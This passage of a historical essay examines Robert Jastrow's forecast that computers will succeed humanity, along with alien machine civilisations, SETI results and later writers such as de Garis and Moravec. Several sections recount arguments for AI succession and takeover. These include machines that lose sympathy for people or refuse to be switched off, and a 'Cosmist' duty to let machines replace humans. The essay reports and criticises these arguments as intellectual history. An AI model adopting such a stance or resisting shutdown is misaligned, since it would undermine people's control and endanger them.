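Roszak, a historian best known for his work on the counterculture of the 1960s, cared less about whether a transfer would work than about why anyone would want one. In *From Satori to Silicon Valley* he called Jastrow's vision "a kind of high tech Manicheanism". The Manichaeans, followers of a religion of late antiquity, believed that evil matter had imprisoned the light and that the faithful had to free it. Roszak saw in Jastrow the same longing to free pure reason from the physical facts of life, especially sex.

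Roszak traced the wish to escape death back to Pythagoras and Plato, who saw mathematics as the purest expression of eternal existence, and then to Descartes, who separated the calculating mind from perishable matter. Because computers calculate, he believed people had come to attach the same wish to them. He thought Jastrow had taken "I think, therefore I am" to its literal extreme. On this reasoning, if a person is only a thinking brain, and silicon can simulate that brain, then the person survives.

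Much of this fits Jastrow, whose phrase "the weakness of the mortal flesh" could come from a sermon. The comparison with Descartes fits less well. Descartes believed that the mind was not material, whereas Jastrow expected a machine to hold a mind because he thought the brain was already a mass of circuits. Moravec, however, conceded something to Roszak's side of the argument when he concluded, from a purely material account of thought, that a mind that can be copied has an identity apart from its machinery. This is why his title includes the word "dualism".

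A fear of death may explain why people like the idea of mind transfer, but it doesn't affect whether the scientist is in the machine. Roszak's better point was about the assumption in step 2, which he put as "Delete the body and identity remains intact." Anyone who doubts this assumption can reject Jastrow's conclusion without any theory about Manichaeans.

### Fifteen years or a million

Jastrow's dates for all this are hard to reconcile.

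| Event | When | Where he gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| People see the computer as an emergent form of life | about 1993 | *Time* |
| Silicon entities regulate society | twenty-first century | *Penthouse* |
| The partnership ends | before "very long" | *Time* |
| The highest intelligence on Earth is no longer biological | some time in the next 6 billion years | *Penthouse* |
| The new species has evolved | in about a million years | *Time* |

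The third and fifth lines conflict most sharply, though both come from the same page of one essay. If the new species takes a million years to arrive, a partnership that lasts until then would last longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. A short partnership would mean that either the new species arrives much sooner or the time between the partnership's end and its arrival is unexplained.

Jastrow's growth curve makes the million years seem even stranger. At a tenfold gain every eight years, computers that matched the brain in the 1990s would be a million times more powerful by the 2040s. In 640 years, their power would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth would have to reach a limit long before a million years had passed, although Jastrow saw "no natural limit".

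The figure seems to come from human evolution. Jastrow wrote that "the history of life suggests" it, and in the same essay he gave man's age as a "mere million" years. His later book on space exploration, *Journey to the Stars*, mentions that the human brain has doubled in size over the last million years. The pace of human evolution is a reasonable guide to how long a new species of ape might take to emerge, but it has nothing to do with circuits, whose rapid improvement was his whole reason for expecting silicon to win.

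He may have used the slow figure because his argument didn't need a faster one. In the next sentence he turns to planets billions of years older than the Earth and argues that life there must already have passed through this stage, which would be true whether the stage took a thousand years or a million. Or he may have thought of the computers of 1993 as the first primitive members of a line that would take a million years to mature, which would explain why he called them "emergent". Neither reading explains why the partnership should be brief.

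On one timetable, the grandchildren of Jastrow's readers might see the end of the partnership, while on the other it would outlast anyone those readers could imagine. He does not seem to have settled the question later. In *Journey to the Stars* he wondered whether older civilisations might wait another billion years before they found "mankind's descendants" worth talking to, but he did not say whether those descendants would be flesh or silicon.

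### Whether the three outcomes are compatible

The outcomes can be read as a sequence in which people and computers work together for a while, the computers surpass them, and those people who can arrange it move into machines before they die. The *Time* essay describes the first two stages, and the book adds the third.

Who the successors are depends on whether machines replace human beings or human minds are transferred into machines. In *Time* the successors are a new species that "will arise out of man" and surpass him. In the last pages of the book, the mind in the machine is a human being who has changed his body. If everyone made the change, it would be odd to say that something else had succeeded human beings, since they would have moved into the machines themselves.

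People who moved into computers might not stay the same for long. A scientist who did so would bring a human mind with him, and he would soon be living among minds that had been growing without limit. He could remain as he was and fall behind, much as he would have in his human body, or he could enlarge his mind until it was hard to say what was left of him. Moravec, who wanted mind transfer partly so that people could keep up with the machines, expected the idea of a separate "you" to become fuzzy. Mind transfer may therefore delay the replacement of human beings more than it prevents it.

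Jastrow's other forecast, that a newer brain would join the cortex, would fit better with a lasting partnership. He says the reptile brain still competes with reason for control of the body. A human cortex with a silicon brain on top of it might be in a similar position, as a source of old, strong impulses.

### Whether Jastrow welcomed it

Jastrow wrote warmly of this outcome, calling silicon life "mature", the brain in the computer "liberated", and the machines the next stage of perfection. These words praise the outcome without giving a reason to think it good. An acorn matures into an oak, but one can say the same of humanity and silicon life only by already accepting the ladder of evolutionary progress that Gould rejected.

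Jastrow came closest to giving a reason why this succession might be good in *Penthouse*, where he said that silicon beings might have aesthetic perceptions "far beyond our imagining" and understand the harmony of the cosmos better than people can. If a universe is better for containing more understanding and more delight in beauty, their arrival could be an improvement. But this depends on whether they would feel anything, and Jastrow said only that they might have emotions of some kind. The argument also leaves out what people would lose. Jastrow was surprisingly calm about that loss. He apparently did not think that being surpassed by a computer would rob man of his dignity, although he told an interviewer a few years later that an accidental origin would.

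Jastrow expected silicon life to succeed humanity and seems to have liked the idea, but he argued only that it would happen. He wrote about it as an astronomer might write about the future of the sun. But unlike the sun, which will change whatever anyone does, computers improve because people choose to build them.

"We are still in control," Jastrow wrote in *Time*, and in the same sentence he turned to how fast the machines were improving. His two magazine pieces of 1978 mention several means of keeping that control. People supplied the electricity and spare parts and manufactured every new computer. Programmers chose the computers' drives, and Jastrow wrote in *Penthouse* that a computer would die if people wanted it to. In the *Time* essay, Jastrow does not consider whether people might use any of these powers to slow the machines down, or who would decide which drives to install. Hugo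 de Garis, an AI researcher, later warned that people might go to war with one another over whether to build such machines.

The symbiosis would make refusal harder. A threat to cut off the power is credible only if those who make it can live without the computers. Once each side is "completely dependent on the other for survival", as Jastrow put it, people who cut the power would be killing themselves too. If the machines then learned to maintain themselves, people would still depend on them but would have nothing left to withhold. The time to bargain was therefore near the beginning, when Kemeny asked for understanding and foresight and most of society could still manage without computers.

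## Extraterrestrials as older machine intelligences

Jastrow believed that machines had already succeeded their makers on many older planets, and that human beings would soon hear from them. He made the case in a few sentences near the end of his *Time* essay. Its steps are these:

1. Most planets are billions of years older than the Earth.
2. Life is common in the universe.
3. Where there is life, intelligence and technology usually follow.
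4. Within about a million years of reaching our present stage, a technological species gives way to its machines.
5. The machines last.
6. The oldest intelligent beings in the universe are therefore machines.

Only the claim about the ages of planets comes from astronomy. Jastrow openly assumed that life was common. He based the rise of intelligence on the history of animals on Earth, and the change from biology to machines on his own forecast for Earth, which had not yet come true. He never stated that the machines would last, although his remarks about immortal silicon imply it. The argument needs that claim, because the machines on older planets might otherwise have stopped working.

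In *Time* he wrote that life on these planets "must long since have passed through the stage we are about to enter". He was more careful in the *Penthouse* interview that Afflictor excerpts, adding "if they exist" when he mentioned the older beings.

### The ages of the planets

In 1978 nobody had found a planet outside the solar system. The following year the University of Maryland hosted "Where Are They?", a symposium on the failure to observe extraterrestrials. The astronomer Virginia Trimble, whose report is on the website of NAAPO, an Ohio group of radio astronomers, wrote that planets like the Earth might orbit half the stars in the Galaxy or one in a million. Jastrow must therefore have been reasoning from the ages of stars. Trimble put the average age of stars in the Galaxy's disc at about 6 billion years, against 4.6 billion for the sun. On those figures a typical planet would be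 1.4 billion years older than the Earth, so "billions" slightly overstated the difference.

Later estimates fit his argument better. Rocky planets need heavy elements made by earlier stars, so they began to form somewhat later than stars did. Charles Lineweaver allowed for this delay in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe* (2001). He found that about 74 per cent of the Earth-like planets of sun-like stars are older than the Earth, and that such planets are on average 1.8 billion years older, give or take 0.9 billion. The oldest are about 6.4 billion years older than the Earth, according to *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial Planet Formation*. *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016) gives average ages of 7 billion years around stars roughly like the sun and 8 billion around red dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer. Astronomers have also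 dated one very old system directly. The Earth-sized planets of the star KOI-3158 are about 11.2 billion years old, according to *KOI-3158* (2015), so when the Earth formed they were already older than it is now.

Jastrow was right that most planets are older than ours, and nearly right that most are older by billions of years. But if the change to machines takes a million years, his argument requires a lead of only a million years, and planets whose ages range over 11 billion years will seldom be that close in age.

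The claim holds best for our own part of the universe. Light from remote galaxies takes billions of years to reach us, so a telescope powerful enough to show their planets would show them when they were young. Once *Terrestrial planets across space and time* accounts for this delay, the average age of the rocky planets drops to 1.7 billion years.

An old planet may not have old inhabitants, because intelligence can take billions of years to appear. It took about four and a half billion years on Earth. Elsewhere it might take three billion, or more than ten billion, which is longer than a star like the sun lasts. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven J. Dick (2003) collected several estimates that allow for this. One put the median age of extraterrestrial civilisations at 1.7 billion years, and another put the appearance of the first ones at 3.7 billion years ago.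 Dick thought intelligence could have arisen in our Galaxy four or five billion years ago. All these figures take the Earth's pace as a guide, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand to affect Jastrow's argument.

Jastrow illustrated the gap by writing that the highest form of life on Earth a billion years ago was a worm. According to Gould's account of the fossils, only bacteria and blue-green algae existed then, so Jastrow's comparison understates the gap.

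### How many of them would be machines

Dick expressed the argument as a ratio. If a technological civilisation spends a time B in biological form and lasts for a total time L, the share of civilisations that are still biological at any given moment is about B/L. Dick took B as a thousand years and L as a billion, which makes one civilisation in a million biological. Using Jastrow's million years for the change from biological form instead gives one in a thousand.

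The answer depends heavily on L, whose value nobody knows. Our own civilisation, the only example we have, has used radio for little more than a century. With Dick's figure for B, one civilisation in ten would be biological if machine civilisations usually fail after ten thousand years. If most civilisations collapse before they build thinking machines, nearly all would be biological.

Dick argued that the biological stage would be short because of what he called the Intelligence Principle: "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". A society that didn't improve its intelligence would lose out to one that did. The principle has the same role in his argument as the evolutionary trend has in Jastrow's, but Dick also gave a cause. He admitted, though, that nobody has a theory of cultural evolution that could predict even our own future. In *Xenology*, Robert Freitas suggested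 several reasons why a species might never develop such machines, including taboos, a shortage of minerals and a plentiful supply of slaves. He repeated a story that the Roman emperor Vespasian, offered a device that would make building cheaper, bought the only model and had it destroyed. If such cases are uncommon, they hardly change the ratio, but they still contradict Jastrow's claim that the transition "must" happen.

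### Where the argument becomes circular

Jastrow believed in alien machines because he expected computers to succeed people on Earth, so he could not also use the alien machines as a reason to expect it. If other species had given way to their machines, that would be good evidence that ours will too, but nobody had observed an alien of any kind. Jastrow sometimes wrote as though he had such evidence. He told the readers of *Time* that they would "meet our future" when the message came, and in *The Enchanted Loom* he called silicon the mature form of intelligent life, as if the Earth were late in reaching a stage that others had passed.

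Anyone who accepts that technological species soon give way to machines, and that such species are common and started long ago, can infer that the universe contains old machines. But this inference doesn't support the forecast for Earth, because it already assumes that technological species give way to machines. Someone who doubts that forecast has even more reason to doubt the claim about other planets, which needs extra premises about life and survival. A message from an extraterrestrial machine would have been independent evidence, and Jastrow gave a date for such a message.

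### Waiting for an answer to *I Love Lucy*

Television signals had been leaking into space for about three decades when Jastrow wrote. He said that the signals had already passed about 50 stars like the sun, that "our neighbors know we are here", and that their message would arrive in another 15 or 20 years.

Signals and replies both travel at the speed of light, so even an immediate answer to a broadcast arrives two years later for every light-year of distance. A broadcast from 1950 could therefore bring a reply by 1998 only from within 24 light-years. *I Love Lucy*, which Jastrow mentioned, first aired in October 1951, so a reply to it by 1998 could come only from within about 23 light-years. Viewers at that distance would have had to reply by about 1975, three years before his essay appeared.

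Jastrow did not say where he got his figure of 50 stars. Astronomers now know of roughly 65 to 70 stars of classes F, G and K within 33 light-years. These classes range from somewhat hotter than the sun to much cooler. Scaling by volume gives a little over 40 such stars within 28 light-years, the distance a signal sent in 1950 had travelled by 1978. His count was therefore about right if all three classes count as "like the sun", but the signals had passed about ten stars if only the sun's own class of yellow stars counts.

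Only about 27 of the F, G and K stars were close enough for a reply to arrive by 1998. The Galaxy has something like 100 billion stars, and Trimble says at least a tenth have about the sun's mass. For those 27 stars to include an average of one civilisation, the Galaxy would need some 370 million civilisations at once. Carl Sagan and Frank Drake, two leading optimists, generally assumed that a technological civilisation lasts about a million years, which on their reckoning meant about a million civilisations. With that many, the chance of finding one among the 27 stars was about 1 in 370.

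### Whether anyone could have picked up the signals

A shell of television signals grows weaker with the square of its distance. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, worked out how far away our own best instruments could detect a copy of the Earth. They considered several kinds of radio transmission:

| Transmission | Greatest distance for detection |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, which astronomers use to study planets and asteroids | 12,000 light-years |
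| NASA's signals to its distant spacecraft | 65 light-years |
| Steady leakage, calculated for mobile-phone networks | 4.0 light-years |
| A transmitter like the one on the Voyager probes | 0.97 light-years |

These distances assume an hour of observing with the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope still under construction. Sheikh and colleagues put television in the same class as the phone networks. The nearest star system is slightly more than four light-years away, so such leakage from there would be slightly too faint to detect. At 24 light-years, it would be 36 times weaker than at the limit of detection.

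An earlier study, *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011), reached much the same conclusion about television itself. It cites a calculation that 1980 technology could have detected the Earth from a few light-years away, and finds that the Parkes radio telescope in Australia could not have picked up our television pictures even from Alpha Centauri. Planetary radar reaches much farther, but its beams are narrow and intermittent, and a planet between them receives nothing. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) compares the beams to the pins in a pincushion.

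Detection is still possible. Weaker signals need larger antennas to receive them. The astronomer Seth Shostak has suggested that aliens within a few hundred light-years could find us with an antenna as big as Chicago, which beings a billion years ahead of us could presumably build.

Jastrow predicted that these beings would reply to us, but he had just written that they must be as different from us as we are from creatures in the ooze, and people do not try to communicate with such creatures. More advanced beings could find us more easily, but Jastrow had less reason to expect a reply from them. Dick thought that machine intelligences would be more interested in receiving messages from biological beings than in sending any. He also allowed that their minds might differ from ours so much that communication would be impossible.

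### What the searches have found

By the time of the Maryland symposium, radio astronomers had been searching for extraterrestrial signals for about twenty years. In one of the larger searches, Jill Tarter and her colleagues examined 207 nearby sun-like stars. Ben Zuckerman, who had run another, summed up the results as "nobody has reported seeing anything". Trimble added that these searches would have needed to be a million times more sensitive to detect the Earth from a nearby star. They could have detected only a very powerful beam aimed straight at us at the right moment.

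That limitation matters less for Jastrow than for most people who hoped for a signal, because he predicted a deliberate message to the Earth. No such message had arrived by his deadline of 1998.

The largest search since then is Breakthrough Listen, which the investor Yuri Milner began in 2015 with a pledge of $100 million over ten years. It has used a fifth to a quarter of the observing time on two of the world's largest steerable radio telescopes, and also looks for laser light. In 2019 it recorded a promising signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, but its scientists later traced the signal to interference from human technology. As of late 2026, no search has found a confirmed signal from another civilisation.

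The silence shows that Jastrow's date was wrong, but it is a poor test of his idea that older intelligences are made of silicon. His prediction required neighbours who existed, noticed our television, chose to answer and did so in a form we would recognise. The failure of any one of these conditions would explain the silence, and they depend little on what the neighbours are made of.

Timing could also explain why we have detected no signals. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) models the sun's neighbourhood as a set of shells and points out that for us to detect another planet's signals, its space age must overlap with ours, allowing for the time the signals take to arrive. If a civilisation transmits for a thousand years at some random time in five billion, the chance that its signals are passing us at any given moment is one in five million. This is a good explanation for those who think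 civilisations are short-lived, but Jastrow could not use it because he thought silicon life might last for ever.

### Life may be rare

Jastrow's assumption that life is common may be wrong, and several speakers at the Maryland symposium thought so. Some calculated the chance of a working protein or strand of DNA forming at random from simpler chemicals during the lifetime of the Earth, and got less than one in a billion billion. Trimble suspected that life had begun by a more direct route, but nobody could say what it was. Two speakers calculated what fraction of planetary systems contain a world that stays habitable for billions of years, and their answers were 1 in 120 and 1 in a million.

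The Earth offers one hint in Jastrow's favour. Life seems to have appeared here almost as soon as the planet was cool enough, which Lineweaver took as a sign that it starts readily. But a single case is weak evidence, particularly when the people examining it are its product. Even if life arose on only one planet in the universe, the inhabitants of that planet would find that it had arisen there. Perhaps intelligence takes so long to evolve that observers appear only on planets where life started early.

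Better astronomy has not much narrowed the odds that other civilisations exist. In *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) estimate that the observable universe contains about 10¹⁸ habitable planets like the Earth, a few times 10¹⁷ of them older than ours. Because at least one civilisation exists, they put a loose lower limit of a few in 10¹⁸ on the chance that a habitable planet ever has one. The true chance could be anywhere between that limit and near certainty. If it is close to the limit, ours might be the only civilisation there has ever been.

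Life could also be common but technology rare. Trimble mentioned whales and dolphins, which are intelligent but have built nothing, and admitted that she did not know how to estimate a probability from them. Jastrow's argument does not extend to such species, because a species has to build computers before computers can succeed it.

### Hart and Tipler

We would be much more likely to have neighbours if older civilisations had spread from star to star, but then they should have reached us as well. The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that a civilisation capable of space travel would fill the Galaxy within a few million years, because each colony could send out more colonists. Nobody has colonised the Earth, where all living things share much the same chemistry and genetic code. Hart concluded that the Galaxy has no other civilisations.

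At the Maryland symposium, the radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner answered the objection that most civilisations might prefer to stay at home. He argued that if a million civilisations have existed, only one of them needed to want to leave.

The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to machines. He imagined probes that travel to a star, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies on. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*, a single civilisation that launched them could by now have reached every star. As a rough calculation, stars in our part of the Galaxy are about ten light-years apart, so a probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light takes a thousand years to reach the next one. It might take another thousand to copy itself. Crossing a galaxy 80,000 light-years wide then takes 8,000 hops, or 16 million years. There would be enough probes,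 because doubling 37 times turns one into more than 100 billion. Shostak, in *Living Machines*, also estimates a few tens of millions of years, in a galaxy about ten billion years old.

This argument is stronger against Jastrow than against someone who expects biological aliens. Biological travellers would age on the way and need somewhere habitable to land. Jastrow's silicon beings don't die, are hard to damage and have had billions of years to make the trip. Nearly all the traits he cited to show that they were superior to us also make their absence harder to explain.

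Several replies would save the machines:

- They may be here already. At the symposium, the astronomer Michael Papagiannis suggested that colonists used to living in capsules would settle in the asteroid belt, where a capsule a kilometre wide would look much like an asteroid.
- They may have no wish to spread. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) discusses the physicist Frank Wilczek, who thinks that there are plenty of older civilisations but that their machine minds may stay small and inconspicuous. A compact mind has one clear advantage, since its signals have less far to travel.
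- They may be leaving us alone. Good (1980), in *The Chief Entities*, proposed that a peaceful galactic government keeps the Earth as part of a zoo, where we make "good material for doctoral theses".
- They may destroy other life instead of talking to it. Dick cites the science-fiction writer Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, death machines that hunt down living things, and the suggestion by David Brin that such probes would explain the silence. They would not explain why the Earth is still here.

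Von Hoerner's point applies to these replies too. Every machine in the Galaxy would have to prefer staying small or protecting primitive planets, since a single exception could fill the Galaxy. Wilczek's suggestion is the least vulnerable to this objection, because the speed of light is the same for every machine, but even a small machine might send out small probes. Good relied on government, which he thought would have had ample time to settle any conflicts. He also expected his zookeepers to reveal themselves soon after human beings built their first ultraintelligent machine, a prediction that could be checked.

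### Earlier and later writers

Other writers had imagined a Galaxy populated by old machines before Jastrow did. Good's essay revises a piece he published in *The Listener* in June 1965. In it he reasoned that a civilisation 100 million years ahead of ours would have invented the ultraintelligent machine about 100 million years ago, unless some galactic police force had stopped it. His "Chief Entities" might be machines or hybrids he called biomachines. In *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966), Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway warned that any biological society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to dominate it. Another book published that year, by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, ended with a chapter on artificial intelligence and galactic civilisations. According to Dick, this book completely overshadowed MacGowan and Ordway's.

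Arthur C. Clarke quoted both Good and MacGowan and Ordway in his 1968 Playboy essay. The essay was mainly about our own machines, which he thought might one day head out into galactic space and leave people in charge of the solar system again, perhaps reluctantly. Dick says that artificial intelligence plays very little part in Clarke's fiction apart from HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But in the novel of *2001*, also published in 1968, the aliens who visited the Earth's ape-men had later moved their brains, and then their thoughts alone, into machines. This is close to Jastrow's whole story, including the mind transfer, and it appeared ten years before his essay.

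Jastrow mentioned none of these writers in *Time*. The only authority he named there on the future of people and computers was Kemeny. He may have read them or worked the idea out himself, since anyone who knows the ages of the stars and believes in thinking machines can reach it quickly.

Some later works with similar ideas also leave Jastrow out. Shostak said in *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010) that humanity's main role in the universe might be to create its successor, and he wanted searches to look for machines. His *Living Machines* does not mention Jastrow. Dick credits MacGowan and Ordway, the physicist Paul Davies and Shostak with raising the possibility of a postbiological universe, but his long list of references omits Jastrow. The British astronomer Martin Rees, writing for BBVA OpenMind, draws on Good and Kurzweil. He does not name Jastrow, though his description of creatures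 six billion years from now who are as different from us as we are from a bug is close to Jastrow's imagery.

Rees also thinks that life may be unique to Earth, and he gives current searches a few per cent chance of success at best. If astronomers do detect a signal, he expects it to come from something electronic, because a technological species may remain organic for only a few centuries while its machines could go on for billions of years. He doubts that the signal would be a message. It might be a by-product, or even a malfunction, of a machine we could not understand, and a well-compressed transmission would look like noise to us. Some minds might float between the stars and do nothing to reveal themselves. Silence would not count against this claim, which makes it safer than Jastrow's but much harder to test.

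## How the book was received and whom it influenced

Kirkus and Gould both admired Jastrow's writing but distrusted his science, and both wrote little about whether computers would succeed people. Within ten years that idea was well known, but mostly through other writers. The clearest sign that any of them knew *The Enchanted Loom* is an entry in the reference list of a 1990 philosophy paper.

### Kirkus and other readers

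Kirkus, which reviews new books for libraries and booksellers, gave *The Enchanted Loom* a one-paragraph review in 1981. The reviewer thought Jastrow was good at condensing and simplifying, and that he conveyed the importance and excitement of his subject, but called his prospect of a union between people and machines "baroque conjecture" and wished for "more facts and less fancy".

The reviewer compares Jastrow with Carl Sagan, whose book on the evolution of intelligence, *The Dragons of Eden*, had won a Pulitzer Prize in 1978. The reviewer says both men had read widely about brains and fossils and kept what suited them, and both saw the brain as a marvellously miniaturised lump of circuits. The most damaging complaint in the review is that Jastrow presented as fact many points that specialists were still disputing in their journals. An ordinary reader cannot tell which points those are.

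The Kirkus reviewer gave one specific example, finding the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel "blurred" in Jastrow's account. The two had just won a Nobel Prize for showing how the brain processes what the eye sees. Many cells early in the visual system respond best to a small round spot of light in one place. Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the cortex that respond instead to a line or edge at a particular angle, and suggested that each combines signals from several earlier cells whose spots lie in a row. The reviewer may have meant passages like one described in a reader's notes on the website of an Indian computer science department. According to the notes, Jastrow described a nerve cell that pools the output of hundreds of retinal cells and turns it into a little round patch of light. In fact, such a cell only signals that light has fallen on a particular patch of the retina. The same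 reader judged the book "downright incorrect in places" but enjoyed the storytelling and the illustrations.

Kirkus and Gould also read Jastrow's prediction differently. In the Kirkus summary, people and machines become partners and look for older civilisations that have already done the same. Gould's review in The New York Review of Books describes a change from carbon to silicon, with the contents of a human mind transferred into a machine. Jastrow's text supports both readings. Gould added that others had already made the argument about computers, though less eloquently.

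Many people who picked up Jastrow's book may not have known that it argued silicon life would succeed humanity. A description on a book-swapping site mentions breakthroughs in "astronomy, biology, and the brain sciences" and a new view of human destiny, but not computers. There is little evidence that the book stayed in print. An Indian website dates it to 1983 but gives it the same book number as the 1981 hardback, so the later date could refer to a reprint or be a mistake.

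### Talk of thinking machines in the early 1980s

*Time* gave Jastrow a page for his forecast in 1978, but in 1982 its essay *The Mind in the Machine* took almost the opposite view. The essay begins with a factory robot that had crushed a man to death in Japan the year before, then turns to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), whose citizens shut their machines away in a museum because they feared for their souls. It also reprints part of a conversation with ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the patient's remarks into questions. When a patient said that ELIZA was like her father in some ways, the program asked what resemblance she saw. Jastrow may have had this kind of program in mind when he wrote that computers could hold a "somewhat distracted" conversation.

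Time's essayist gave several reasons for thinking such programs were no threat, one of which was that no computer could want anything. Computers had simulated the Apollo 11 flight beforehand, guided the spacecraft and fired the rocket that slowed the lunar module, but the essayist held that people reached the moon because they wanted to go. Jastrow had already answered this objection by arguing that programmers can give a machine whatever drives they like. Nobody had tried to give the Apollo computers a wish to reach the moon, so their lack of one is poor evidence about what is possible.

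The essay quotes a better argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He held that human thought is so bound up with moods, bodily skills and a person's long-term sense of himself that nobody can extract a set of explicit beliefs that could replace it. This was a serious objection to most AI programs of the time, which consisted of explicit facts and rules. It applies less clearly to Jastrow, who expected intelligence to come from enough circuits with enough connections and hoped that machines would learn by association.

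The essayist then supposed, for the sake of argument, that someone had reproduced the whole mind in steel and plastic. According to Time, people would still be ahead because they always want more and sense what they do not know, whereas a machine cannot yearn for an answer. This reply contradicts its own premise, because a copy of the whole mind would include the yearning.

Time's essayist wrote that only "a handful of zealots and hysterics" seriously believed that machines endangered the human mind. Jastrow expected machines to surpass the mind, but he was cheerful about it rather than alarmed. The essayist was also impatient with people who consoled themselves by listing what computers could not do, and thought that what computers could do might teach people something about their own abilities. The magazine's enthusiasm for computers was growing, and in January 1983 it named the computer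 Machine of the Year in place of its usual Man of the Year.

Publishers were bringing out many books on the subject. Kirkus Reviews (1983) reviewed one by David Ritchie, which favoured the creation of a "supermind", but preferred two others by enthusiasts, Neil Frude's *The Intimate Machine* and G. L. Simons's *Are Computers Alive?* Jastrow also asked the question in Simons's title. By then a reader could easily come across the idea of living or superior computers without reading *The Enchanted Loom*.

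The idea was older than any of these books. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field for the journal *Daedalus*, Bolter (1984) recalled that AI specialists had talked twenty years earlier of creating "nothing less than a new species for the planet". They were outsiders then, but had since won military money and started companies. Bolter expected their work to lose its "messianic quality" as computers became ordinary.

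Bolter's survey also suggests why AI researchers might have had little use for Jastrow's version. In the 1940s some scientists had hoped to imitate the brain's network of nerve cells, but their machines never became more than toys. Since the mid-1950s, he wrote, most of the field had turned from the brain to the mind, writing programs that imitated memory, language or reasoning as operations on symbols. Jastrow's argument from the likeness between nerve cells and circuits would have looked to specialists in 1981 like a return to a failed approach, although it is much closer to the one that later succeeded.

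Bolter discusses an objection from John Searle that applies directly to Jastrow's "electronic monkey", the imitation of life that would improve until nobody could tell it from the original. Searle had argued that a computer following rules for answering questions in Chinese understands no Chinese, just as a man who knew only English would not understand it if he followed the same rules by hand. He saw no more reason for a simulated mind to think than for a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. Bolter thought that Searle was right by the standards of analytic philosophy but might lose the argument anyway, because people who work with computers all day may gradually change what they mean by knowledge. If so, Jastrow's prediction that people would come to "see" computers as alive could come true through a change in how people speak, which would not show that the computers were alive.

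### Hugo de Garis and the artilects

By the end of the 1980s, researchers had returned to networks of artificial nerve cells, an approach they called connectionism. One of them, Hugo de Garis (1990), listed Jastrow's book in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a philosophy journal paper about what might follow from connectionism. In the paper, which he finished in May 1989, he shortened "artificial intellects" to "artilects". He later led a group in Japan that tried to build artificial brains.

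His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Within one or two generations, engineers will build computers with millions or billions of artificial nerve cells. Brain scientists will experiment on these machines, learn how real brains work, and pass the principles back to the engineers.
2. The resulting machines will have great physical advantages. Their signals travel about a million times faster than those in nerves, and they can add as many parts as they like, while genes fix the plan of the human brain.
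3. A sufficiently intelligent machine will experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that work. As it becomes more intelligent it will do this better and faster, until people seem to it as mice seem to people.
4. Nobody will be able to predict what such changes do to its attitudes. Its "moral circuits" may alter so that it loses any sympathy for human beings, and if materials run short it may decide to get rid of the hungriest inferior species.
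5. People must therefore decide beforehand whether to allow anyone to build it.

In step 3, de Garis described machines that would vary and undergo selection without human help. Jastrow's argument lacked this, and Gould had objected that computers do not breed. De Garis drew some odd consequences from the idea. A machine that tests a new design by building a complete offspring may find that the offspring does not want to be switched off. If the parents let every failed experiment live, immortal machines will use up resources. They could stop experimenting and stagnate, accept something like death, or send the surplus into space.

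Step 4 depends on how the machine changes. De Garis reasoned that every mind has top-level structures that nothing above them can judge, so a machine that alters them may have no standard left except survival. But a machine could judge a proposed change by its current goals. If it cares about people and can foresee that the change would make it stop caring, it has a reason to refuse. De Garis's worry is strongest where a machine cannot foresee the effects of its changes, or makes them at random, as he assumed it would. He thought Isaac Asimov's laws, which forbid fictional robots to harm people, would be useless for such machines.

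The paper's most original part is its politics. In Jastrow's magazine pieces, succession simply happens, without a war. De Garis expected human beings to fight one another over it, in a bitter conflict on "a planetary and military scale". He called those who would let the machines evolve freely "Cosmists", because he thought advanced machines would soon leave this "provincial little planet" for the stars. Their opponents, the "Terras", would want human beings to remain dominant on Earth and would see the Cosmists as gambling with the survival of the species. He thought a ban would need something like a world government, which was unlikely to exist within the 20 to 50 years he allowed, and that military powers would refuse to stop in case their rivals built smarter robot soldiers. He considered sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their machines there, but admitted that the machines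 might come back.

A Cosmist could argue that people have a moral duty to begin the next major phase of evolution, and that refusing would be a crime on a cosmic scale. This is close to Jastrow's own enthusiasm for "the next stage of perfection". De Garis made that enthusiasm the programme of one party, but he also presented the opposing party's reply, and so made explicit a choice that Jastrow had passed over.

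It is impossible to say how much of this came from Jastrow. The copy of the paper on de Garis's website lists ten works but refers to only six of them in the text. *The Enchanted Loom* is one of the four it doesn't mention there, along with Christopher Evans's *The Mighty Micro* and Pamela McCorduck's history of AI. The listing is good evidence that de Garis knew of the book, and perhaps that he thought it worth reading.

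The paper's contents do not settle the matter either. De Garis and Jastrow both described a fixed human brain, rapidly improving machines and a next phase of evolution, and both were interested in other intelligences in space. But de Garis could also have found most of these ideas in Good and Clarke, and the "ultra intelligent machine" of his subtitle is Good's term. His paper leaves out the ideas most particular to Jastrow's version, which are Kemeny's partnership, a new brain joining the cortex and a scientist moving into a computer.

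### Moravec's parallel argument

Hans Moravec reached a very similar conclusion at about the same time as Jastrow. He dated the first version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* July 1976 and revised it in 1978. A related essay by Moravec (1977), in *Intelligent Machines*, is dated 3 September 1977. Moravec had therefore written down his version before Jastrow's *Time* essay appeared in February 1978, but Jastrow reached a mass audience first, since Moravec's essay came out in the science-fiction magazine *Analog* only in 1979. Moravec could not have taken the idea from *The Enchanted Loom*, which had not yet been published, and his essay's references do not include Jastrow.

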